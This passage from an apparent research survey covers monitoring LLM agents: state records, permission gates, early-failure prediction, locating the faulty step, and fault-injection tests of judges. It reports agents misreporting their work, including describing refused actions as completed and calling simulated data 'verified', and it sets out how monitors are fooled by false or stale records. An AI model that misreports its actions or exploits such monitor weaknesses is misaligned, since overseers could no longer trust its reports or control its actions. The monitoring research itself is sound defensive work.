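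Keeping count also complicates changes to the policy, because widening a permission can block a task that was previously allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor checks the permissions in that order. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, because the monitor checks that one first. The agent can then no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy prohibited.

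Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed would still work under the new one. In a test with 51 policy changes written by the researchers, it approved all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The test covered only policy changes, so it does not show how many faulty runs the monitor would catch. This kind of check can also approve a dangerous change. For example, raising the limit from one send to two keeps every old task working but permits a second message to Alice.

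### Recording the shape of a run

A monitor can also record the order and type of an agent's actions without storing many facts. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which does this for agents that fix bugs. LivePlan keeps a graph in which each distinct action is a node and each arrow leads to the next action. It also keeps a sequence of phases: finding the code, reproducing the bug, editing and validating.

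Before each action, LivePlan adds the proposed step to a temporary copy of the record and looks for ten kinds of drift. A missing phase may mean the agent is about to submit an untested fix. An arrow back to an earlier action means repetition, and more than seven consecutive steps in one phase suggest the agent is stuck. The monitor blocks the most serious kinds of drift, such as skipping validation, and discards the temporary update. It lets actions with milder drift proceed and adds advice. After five consecutive blocks, it lets the agent continue so that a false alarm cannot stop the run forever.

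LivePlan raised the share of issues that agents resolved on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, from 21.8% to 34.1% with DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 52.5% to 58.0% with MiniMax M2.5. Much of the gain came from an LLM that wrote specific advice after an alarm. Fixed messages alone raised the shares to 25.0%, 18.9% and 54.2%, respectively.

As with the notes from outcome contracts, a higher completion rate is only weak evidence of good detection. On the related SWE-bench Verified, unassisted agents resolved about half of the issues, yet 78% of their runs contained some form of drift, so at least half of the successful runs must have contained drift. A monitor that flagged every drift would raise far too many false alarms for an evaluator trying to identify failed runs.

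A monitor that records only phases would also miss the main fault in the refund run. The agent looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility and requested a refund, so no phase is missing. To find the fault, the monitor has to record which item each check covered.

### Records written by a language model

An LLM can record facts from free text or screenshots without a separate rule for each tool. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trains a two-billion-parameter model to monitor agents that use phone apps. At each step, the model reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and its previous record. It then returns a verdict and a new record.

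The record separates what the user has authorised from instructions that came from elsewhere and actions that conflict with the authorisation. This is meant to prevent the monitor from treating text on a web page as the user's request. The record also lists completed operations so that the monitor can detect when the agent repeats one without permission. In one example, the agent looks up a recipient's number in step 2 but selects a different recipient in step 6. By then, step 2 is no longer among the recent steps that the model receives, but the number is still in the record.

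To measure the record's effect, the researchers trained versions of the monitor with different parts missing. They tested these versions on 210 runs that contained violations and 210 harmless counterparts in which the user had authorised the same operations. They also selected 35 pairs of identical actions, where the monitor had to allow the authorised action and block the unauthorised one.

| Record | Violations blocked | Harmless runs with a block | Correct pairs, of 35 |
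|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation fields and progress | 82.8% | 20.5% | 22 |
| Authorisation fields only | 80.7% | 25.2% | 18 |
| Free-form summary and progress | 77.6% | 23.8% | 18 |
| Progress only | 73.1% | 31.9% | 7 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.7% | 7 |

Without a record, the monitor still blocked 72.8% of violations, presumably because many actions looked suspicious by themselves. But it rarely distinguished authorised from unauthorised versions of the same action, getting only 7 pairs right. The authorisation fields accounted for most of the record's benefit, while the list of completed operations had an effect small enough to be chance. The monitor also caught more violations with separate fields than with a free-form summary, which made its output 60% longer.

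*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) found an advantage for prose in a different setting. An LLM read each finished run once and wrote a record of it, without knowing which rules the run would be checked against. Another instance of the same 12-billion-parameter model then checked the record against each rule. On four rules that combined several facts, the checker's AUC was 0.777 with a chronological account, 0.705 with a record divided into seven fixed sections, and 0.706 with the full transcript. A 31-billion-parameter model reached only 0.713 with the full transcript.

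The two studies may differ because of what their designers knew in advance. MobileGrail's fields suit one question, whether the user authorised an action. The writer in the other study did not know the rules in advance, so fixed sections may have omitted something important. A shop that already knows its refund rules is closer to MobileGrail's case. Nagarajan and colleagues also wrote their records with the complete run available, so their results do not show how accurate such a record would be if the model updated it step by step.

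Prose records performed worse when a rule required arithmetic. On rules about the number of orders changed or the total amount charged, the larger model with the full transcript had an AUC 0.080 higher than the smaller model with a record. Code can keep such totals exactly, which suggests a mixed design in which an LLM interprets the user's messages and code updates amounts, statuses and counts from tool results.

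### Showing the record or enforcing it

Zhang, Kweon and Han built a project monitor with a mixed design of this kind and used it to compare ways of acting on a record. On 10-step projects, a Qwen3 model that did not reason before each turn completed 38% flawlessly when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%. A direct instruction derived from the record, such as "already done", raised it to 84%, and a gate that also refused forbidden actions raised it to 98%. In one project, the agent repeated a finished step even though the checklist marked it as done.

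When the same model reasoned before each turn, the four figures were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%. Better agents may therefore gain less from a gate. A gate also has little to correct if an agent rarely breaks the rules. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that seldom attempted a forbidden change.

Blocking an action can create a false success if the agent does not learn of the block in time. The smaller model described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed when the notice arrived only on the next turn, and none of 89 when it arrived in the same turn. In the refund run, a monitor that blocks line 7 must therefore return the refusal as the result of the call, before the agent writes line 8.

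### What goes wrong with records

Necessary fields are often missing from a record because nobody logged them. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of agent runs and found no real timestamps and no structured descriptions of how the environment had changed. They recommend storing twelve fields for every event, including the time, who acted, where a value came from, an approval ID, and the state before and after the event.

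A monitor that requires user approval makes sense only if the agent's workflow gives the user a chance to approve, because better logging cannot recover an approval that was never given. In tau-bench, where the policy requires confirmation before changes, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission from the customer before the agent made a change. The figure was 0.6% in STAC, a collection of attacks that spread harm over several tool calls.

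Stale entries are harder to notice because they were once correct. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents that had to work out from their history which locks were currently on before moving files. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to report a lock's old value after the lock had changed. Agents given reasoning written for a slightly different history followed it even where it contradicted their own history. The experiment did not involve monitors, but it suggests that a judge given both a stale record and the correct transcript might still follow the record.

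False tool results can also enter the record. If the eligibility service wrongly approves the toaster, the monitor will accept every later refund that depends on that approval. Outcome contracts can catch some bad results before they enter the record, but not plausible ones. An attacker may also plant text that the monitor treats as a trusted entry. Kekatos and colleagues found that false entries could defeat their check on payees. They then accepted a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made, which stopped the tested attack without losing any detections. This would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

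A gate enforces false entries in its record as strictly as correct ones, so even a few false entries can make it useless. Zhang, Kweon and Han deliberately corrupted their project records by changing which steps were marked as done and deleting prerequisites. The share of flawless projects fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 corruptions per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

Records written by an LLM can also lose details when the model repeatedly rewrites them. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (Li, Yeh and Li, 2026) studied models that read a long text in pieces and rewrite one block of notes after each piece. It measured how often the answer to a question entered the notes and how often it was still there at the end. The rate of entry stayed stable as the text grew, but the rate of retention fell below 30% at 896,000 tokens.

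A small risk of losing an entry in each rewrite becomes a large risk over many rewrites. If an entry survives each rewrite with probability p, and the rewrites are independent, it survives n of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

Li and colleagues divided the notes into four blocks without changing their total size, and let the model rewrite only one block at a time, the one it had left unchanged longest. Retention at 896,000 tokens rose to 74%, and the share of correct answers rose from 22% to 50%. They tested question answering, so the gain for a monitor may differ. A monitor can apply the idea more directly by letting the model edit single fields, so that recording a new shipping address doesn't affect the list of eligibility checks.

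### A verified record over 100 turns

A record of state can be far more useful than the conversation it replaces, provided it stays correct. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory work and project milestones. Each turn reported one or more changes and asked a question, such as how many crates a warehouse now held. The model received either the entire conversation, including its own earlier answers, or the new message and a summary of the current state.

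With the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. With the summary, it was between 65% and 71% over turns 21 to 100. Averaged over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary, depending on the model. Harder questions do not explain the drop, because even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full conversation, compared with 82–86% with the summary.

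Şenol measured how accurately the agent answered, not how accurately a monitor judged the agent. The summary was also always correct, because an exact solver computed it from the events. A real update rule would sometimes misread a message, and Şenol expects model-written summaries to do worse. The result is therefore an upper reference for what a compact record can achieve.

The summary also shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. The three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are much weaker than current ones. Even the hardest questions were too easy for the planned test of a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, so the collapse may not be as large in newer agents.

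Şenol also tested whether a monitor could detect the collapse without the correct answers. The candidate signals were agreement between repeated answers, contradictions in the reasoning, and similar wording across repeated replies. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Meanwhile, the coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model could reason consistently from a wrong state once it had adopted one.

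None of these signals gave a robust early warning across models. Even in the runs with a correct summary, where accuracy declined only because of planned increases in difficulty, a coherence-based alarm that Şenol had developed on GPT-4o-mini did not transfer well. With Llama-3 70B, it fired in 11 of 18 dialogues with a planned change and in 6 of 12 without one. Part of the problem was statistical, because the tested detectors could reliably detect only very large drops in accuracy within a single 100-turn dialogue. But these monitors scored the quality of the model's replies and did not compare them with a record of the task. In the refund run, an agent that kept treating the kettle as the returned item would look just as coherent, but a monitor with the right item in its record could flag the refund before it went out.

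## Warning before a run ends and finding the step at fault

A record of state helps only if somebody knows in advance which facts to record. Many deployments instead have an archive of finished runs, each with a single label, success or failure. A monitor trained on this archive can warn that an unfinished run is likely to fail. Whoever receives the warning then wants to know which step caused the trouble, which is harder to define and to determine.

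### One label for many partial runs

To train a warning monitor, researchers cut each finished run into prefixes (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) and label every prefix. The simplest method gives every prefix the run's final outcome. In the refund run, this marks the order lookup in line 2 as part of a failure, although an agent that handled the return correctly would have made the same lookup. The training data therefore contains the same prefix with opposite labels. From these labels, the monitor can learn how often runs that start this way fail, but not which step caused the failure.

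Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, choose a warning horizon H and label a prefix positive only if the run fails within H further steps. For a run of T steps with outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the prefix that ends at step t gets the label

p(t) = 1 if y = 0 and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0.

An infinite horizon is equivalent to the simple method. With H = 1, the refund run's four steps get the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The eligibility check's label of 1 is misleading, because the agent was right to check the kettle. A finite horizon can also label prefixes as safe when the run is already doomed. For example, if an agent makes a fatal mistake 30 steps before the end, a three-step horizon labels most of the prefixes after the mistake as safe.

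Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, instead have an LLM read each failed run and find the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Prefixes before that error count as on track, so the refund run would get the labels 0, 0, 0 and 1. The LLM's choice was within one step of the human label in 80.0% of the 150 runs they checked. Their monitor counts the loops, errors and repeated actions so far, and queries the agent several times at each step to measure how consistent its decisions are. On tasks from live websites, it reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the agent's model, and no task appeared in both the training and the test data. These better labels require an LLM to read every failed run in the archive.

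### How PrefixGuard scores a step

PrefixGuard needs only the final outcomes. Huang and colleagues process each step as follows:

1. A program converts the step into a record with fixed fields, such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. An LLM proposes the conversion rules once per benchmark, from twelve sample steps, and no LLM runs after that.
2. The program turns the record into a list of 4,096 numbers, which are weighted frequencies of words and word pairs.
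3. A small neural network estimates how likely the step is to belong to each of 16 event categories (32 for one benchmark). Nobody defines the categories. Training shapes them so that they help to predict failure.
4. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that keeps a running summary of a sequence, updates its summary and returns a risk between 0 and 1. The work per step stays the same however long the run gets.
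5. The monitor raises an alert when the risk first reaches a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs that they kept out of training. They record the highest risk each of these n runs reached, sort the values from low to high, and place the threshold just above value number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target false-alarm rate. For tau2-bench, n is 718 and α is 10%, which gives value number 648, so at most 70 of the runs would have raised an alert. The method keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below the target if future successful runs resemble these, though the rate in any one test can be higher.

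### How early the alerts come

Huang and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. WebArena has tasks on websites, TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and SkillsBench tests how well agents use packaged skills. The last column below shows how much of the run remained at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs, counting those the monitor missed as zero.

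| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged before the last step | Successful runs flagged | Share of the run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| tau2-bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| tau2-bench | Unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
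| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The researchers also measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of positive prefixes, which was 0.070 on TerminalBench with a three-step horizon. PrefixGuard scored 0.556 there, compared with 0.489 for the strongest baseline, a recurrent network that saw only each step's tool name and status. PrefixGuard beat every such baseline in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon.

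An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.107 on a sample of 200 TerminalBench prefixes. This low score is weak evidence that the judge could not recognise a run in trouble, because the judge had to estimate whether the run would fail within three steps, which also requires predicting when the agent will stop.

Two details make the results less impressive. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, so the monitor may partly recognise tasks that agents often fail. Huang and colleagues did not test it on new tasks or new agents. The order of events also mattered less than the monitor's design suggests. A simpler network that averaged the word frequencies of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as the GRU in 15 of the 24 combinations. The GRU's advantage appeared mainly at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench.

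### Replaying a run as a path through states

A risk of 0.9 tells an operator to look at a run but not what to look for. For diagnosis, Huang and colleagues build a deterministic finite automaton, a small set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each event. They start with a tree of all the event sequences in the training runs and record what share of the prefixes at each node were positive. They then merge nodes with similar risks. Nodes u and v, with risks r and prefix counts n, can merge only if

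|r_u − r_v| ≤ √(½ ln(2/0.05)) × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v),

and if the same holds for the nodes that follow them. With 100 prefixes at each node, the risks may differ by up to 0.27. With 10,000 at each, they may differ by only 0.03. The resulting automata had 5 to 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the GRU's AUPRC.

In one pair of tau2-bench runs, a customer's phone cannot send picture messages. Both agents diagnose the problem and top up the customer's data. One agent then checks the network mode and switches it from 2G to a faster setting, which fixes the fault. The other calls an unavailable tool and repeats earlier repairs. The failed run's path enters a high-risk state at step 13 of 20 and returns to it at step 19, while the successful run stays in a low-risk state. An operator who compares the two paths with the transcripts can see that the failed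 agent never changed the network mode.

The automaton can also run alongside handwritten rules. The researchers inspected failed retail runs and wrote five rules, such as requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. In 359 retail runs, 21 of the 265 successes and 19 of the 94 failures broke at least one rule. The 21 successes reached the correct final state by a forbidden route, which was detected by the rules rather than the trained network. The rules would work much the same way in a monitor that records state.

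### Sparse evidence, late in the run

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, examined how much of a failed run bears on its failure. Three LLMs read finished runs from five datasets and rated how relevant each turn was to the final outcome. Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high average rating, depending on the dataset. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run (63% in AppWorld).

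The finding explains why copying the outcome to every prefix works poorly, since most of those prefixes contain little sign of what went wrong. Baidya and colleagues therefore train a network to work out which turns matter. It gives each turn k a risk s_k and a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the outcome of the whole run as

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_T s_T.

Suppose three turns have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The predicted risk for the run is the weighted sum, 0.77, and 0.72 of that comes from the last turn. The network is trained only on the run's outcome, so it must learn to put more weight on the turns that help predict that outcome.

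These weights depend on the complete run, which a live monitor does not have. A further network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The monitor keeps the largest weighted risks it has seen and combines them with an ordinary prediction from the prefix. A separate policy then decides whether to alert or wait. It aims to maximise

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay),

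and the operator can change α without retraining. A high value suits a support desk that wants few false alarms, and a low value suits a setting where a late warning is expensive.

When a simple threshold replaced the policy, the added evidence raised the best accuracy from 0.695 to 0.813 on customer-support conversations, but only from 0.748 to 0.768 on AppWorld. Baidya and colleagues also report that each decision cost over 1,000 times less than asking GPT-5.2 at every turn.

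If the relevant evidence usually comes late, very early alerts are somewhat suspect. With an unlimited horizon on tau2-bench, PrefixGuard raised its first alert before the run was half over. The two results come from different datasets, so they don't contradict each other, but alerts that early may reflect the task's difficulty more than the agent's actions.

### Telemetry or arithmetic

Some monitors need no failed runs at all. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that reads telemetry, meaning measurements of each step. These include the type of action, the response time, the length of the output, whether an error occurred, how uncertain the model was about its words, and a numerical fingerprint of the text. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened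 and adds up the surprise:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ),

where z_t is how unusual the prediction error is compared with healthy runs and κ is a small allowance. With κ = 0.5, a run of steps that each have z = 1 adds 0.5 per step, so mild but persistent oddities eventually raise an alarm.

Dubey compared this monitor with a program that recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. An optional coverage check tests whether the agent made every call the task required.

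| | Telemetry monitor | Number check |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Measurements of each step | The stated total and the tool results |
| What it needs in advance | Healthy runs of the same agent on similar tasks | A way to calculate the total; for the coverage check, a list of required calls |
| Failures caught | 54% | 60%, or 96% with the coverage check |
| False alarms | 17% | 0 of 63 runs |
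| Typical misses | Wrong content in an otherwise normal run | Wrong values supplied by the tools |

With no false alarms in 63 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. On 120 later runs, the unchanged check caught 54% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Together with the coverage check, it caught 93% of failures.

The telemetry monitor depends heavily on the agent it was fitted to. When Dubey applied it to a different model on the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Refitting restored its AUROC to 0.885. The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures at a 5% false-alarm target.

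The number check suits only tasks whose answer is a figure that code can recalculate, and it accepts a wrong total if a tool supplied a plausible but wrong price. In the refund run, it would pass the $72.00 unless the program's input included the customer's switch to the toaster. The telemetry monitor would probably not flag the run, because it has no loops, errors or unusual delays.

Dubey also used the alarms to repair runs, returning each flagged run to the last step that gathered facts and continuing from there. This fixed 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

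### Which step counts as the cause

Suppose the agent in the refund run had written itself a plan after line 6, with the entry "authorised refund: $72.00". At least three steps could then count as the one where the run went wrong.

| Name | Definition | In this version of the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The step where the error enters | The entry in the plan |
| Point of no return | The step after which the correct outcome is out of reach | The refund call, if the shop cannot recall the money |
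| Symptom | The step where the failure becomes visible | A later look at the refund record, which shows $72.00 for a $45 toaster |

A developer who wants to fix the agent needs to find the failure's origin, while a monitor that blocks calls has to act before the point of no return. In practice, many failures are noticed only through their symptoms.

The best-known benchmark for this task is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which several agents work together on a question. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. More than one row of the table fits this definition, because correcting either the plan or the refund call would have led to the right refund. Two careful annotators could therefore choose different steps.

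### Searching backwards through dependencies

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM in four stages to look for the earliest step whose correction would have changed the final answer to the expected one. Steps after an error often look wrong only because they build on it, which makes the step at fault hard to identify.

1. **Expectation.** The LLM reads the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. It writes down what kind of answer the task needs and what could go wrong, so that flawed reasoning in the run cannot influence the standard. It then summarises the run in blocks and selects suspicious steps.
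2. **Dependencies.** The LLM labels how each suspicious step relates to the later ones, and FALAT uses the labels to discard candidates.
3. **Correction test.** FALAT keeps the three strongest candidates. For each, the LLM judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. FALAT picks the earliest step that passes.
4. **Comparison with neighbours.** The LLM argues for and against the chosen step and up to two steps on either side of it, and may replace the choice.

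The relations in the second stage do most to separate an error's origin from its consequences.

| Relation of the later step to the earlier one | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Builds on it | If the earlier step was wrong, the search goes back to it |
| Introduces a new error | The later step stays a candidate |
| Repairs its error | The earlier step drops out if its effects end there |
| Repeats it | The repetition drops out unless it adds an error of its own |
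| Does not depend on it | Blame does not pass between them |
| Never uses its output | The earlier step drops out unless other evidence links it to the answer |

In the refund example, the call builds on the plan, so the search would return to the plan.

FALAT correctly identified the annotated step in up to 46.0% of the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, which average about nine steps. On the 58 runs by a hand-built team, which average over 50 steps, its best result was 29.1%. Allowing an error of five steps either way raised this to 49.1%. Without the block summaries, step accuracy fell by 10.3 points on the short runs and 5.0 on the long ones. Rafi and colleagues did not rerun the agents with a corrected step, so the correction test relies on the LLM's prediction of what would have happened.

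### Early faults and unused evidence

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origins of failures in 95 runs, 88 of them from Who&When. An LLM annotator read each run in full and marked the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. The origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of these runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the decisive step.

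Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the origins. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact, result or input. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

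Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the underlying error. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because a faulty plan or task description would have led it to the same error again.

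The study covers only failed runs, so it probably excludes runs in which the agent noticed contradicting evidence and recovered. The results show that failed runs often contain usable evidence, but they don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, or how many false alarms a monitor would raise if it searched successful runs for contradictions. Wang and colleagues also did not have humans check how reliable the LLM's annotations were.

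A text search of the original files gave firmer evidence of a problem with the benchmark. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on the same 58 runs, so its score of 29.1% partly measures agreement with labels that don't reflect these stoppages.

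### What length and position achieve alone

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well simple rules work without reading a run's content. On 660 tau-bench runs, the number of steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. Transcript length scored 0.640 overall, but 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter.

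The best single signal in the comparison was how far the agent model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before each action, lay from the average in successful runs. This distance had an AUROC of 0.787, or 0.679 after removing the effect of length. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give. A text-based detector was less dependable. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, although the agent stayed the same.

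Position can be an even stronger predictor when the task is to name the step at fault. On three sets of tau-bench failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time because of how the failures are labeled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and checked after each database change whether the known correct changes could still produce the target state. In a larger set of 596 failures, 66 (11.1%) had a point after which the target state was no longer reachable. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still reachable. By convention, these failures are labeled at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last.

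On 38 failures with a confirmed point of no return, the best position rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 42.5%. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs are short. The convention of counting the step where the agent gave up as the answer penalises judges that look for an earlier cause. When one LLM judge's instructions explained this convention, its accuracy on airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, still below the 88% for always naming the last step.

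The last-step rule's high scores don't carry over to Who&When, where labels rarely fall on the last step, and FALAT outscores fixed-position guesses there. On runs by automatically assembled teams, FALAT finds the step at fault 46.0% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step and about 26% for always naming the second. On runs by hand-built teams, FALAT scores 29.1% and the best fixed position about 13%, but with only 58 runs, the margin of error is wide. FALAT's lead over CHIEF, a rival system, is also doubtful on these runs, because Rafi and colleagues got 10% to 17% when they reran CHIEF, while Naagarajan and Streif list its published score as 29.3%.

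The comparable test for early warning is an alarm that fires when a run passes a set number of steps. None of PrefixGuard's main baselines uses step count alone, so it is unclear how much of its performance such an alarm would match. Baidya and colleagues give both versions of their predictor a measure of elapsed time, so run length is unlikely to explain the gain from one to the other. Dubey's number check is unaffected because whether a total is wrong doesn't depend on the length of the run.

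## Testing whether the monitor detects failures

Assumptions about a monitor's accuracy can be badly wrong. Dubey simulated a system that calls an LLM judge only when a cheaper monitor finds something suspicious, and assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms 2% of the time. On labelled runs, a real judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms 5% of the time. With the real judge's error rates, the whole system would detect 43% of failures instead of 82%.

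An evaluator needs runs with known faults to test a monitor. Fault injection creates these by inserting one fault into a correct run. The original and modified runs differ only in that fault and its consequences, so the evaluator can compare how often the monitor flags each one to see whether it reacts to the fault.

### From a correct run to a test case

Mohammadi uses this method to test judges on a simulated refund desk. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applies it to agents that read and write medical records. The procedure has five steps:

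1. Collect correct runs and check how the agent reached the final state. Ghafouri had two models attempt 315 tasks twice each, and kept a run only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checks the steps. Scripted runs filled the gaps. All of Mohammadi's clean runs come from a script that follows the procedure exactly.
2. Insert one fault at a known step, for example by deleting a required check.
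3. Replay the edited calls in a fresh copy of the environment. If the edit makes the agent look up a product that does not exist, the replay returns an error. Keeping the old result would create a contradiction that no real run contains, and the monitor might react to that instead.
4. Label whether the fault changes what the monitor reads, and whether the final state is still correct.
5. Run the monitor separately on the faulty run and its clean parent.

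Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a call, to check that judges were not reacting to just any edit. These edits had little effect.

For n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the monitor flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean parent. Paired discrimination is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

which equals the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their parents. A perfect monitor has Δ = 1. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but Δ = 0.

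### A pair from the refund run

We create a clean parent from the refund run by correcting the agent's actions after the customer switches to the toaster. We then remove the toaster's eligibility check to make the faulty copy.

| Line | Clean parent | Faulty copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Customer returns the kettle, then switches to the toaster | Same |
| 7 | Agent checks the toaster's eligibility; the result authorises $40.50 | Deleted |
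| 8 | Agent calls `issue_refund` for $40.50; the result is "queued" | Same |
| 9 | Agent replies, "I have requested a refund of $40.50, and it is being processed." | Same |

Deleting the check does not also introduce a wrong amount, because the agent can still calculate $40.50 from the toaster's price and the fee. The test environment must accept a refund without an eligibility check. Otherwise, the replay would return an error at line 8 and the reply would be false. Mohammadi's refund tool accepts such calls for this reason, and a separate program records that they break the rules.

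The other two failures from the original run can be inserted into the same parent.

| Inserted fault | Final state | Does it change the refund call or its result? | Does it change the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eligibility check on the toaster | Correct (silent fault) | No | No |
| $72.00 instead of $40.50, in both the call and the reply | Wrong (loud fault) | Yes | Yes |
| Reply says that the refund "has gone through" | Correct (silent fault) | No | Yes |

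Where the answer is "no", a monitor that reads only that part gets the same input from both runs, so its expected Δ is zero. A monitor that reads the whole transcript gets different inputs from the two runs in all three cases.

The wrong amount also appears in the reply, as it would with a real agent. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, however, the reply still gave the authorised amount after the agent had refunded a different one. This mismatch gave judges that read every step an extra clue.

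### Five judges on 400 runs

Mohammadi's test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. The table compares two judges based on the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge receives the request and the final reply, while the step judge receives the whole run and instructions to check each step.

| Inserted fault | Final state | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step judge: recall (Δ) |
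|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Correct | Same | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Correct | Same | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the full price without an eligibility check | Correct unless a fee applies | Same | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | Wrong | Same | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
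| Stops before finishing | Wrong | Changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The other three judges were a program with eight rules, a step judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, and a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step judge.

| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
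| 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B, checks each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B, checks each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three 14B samples | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |

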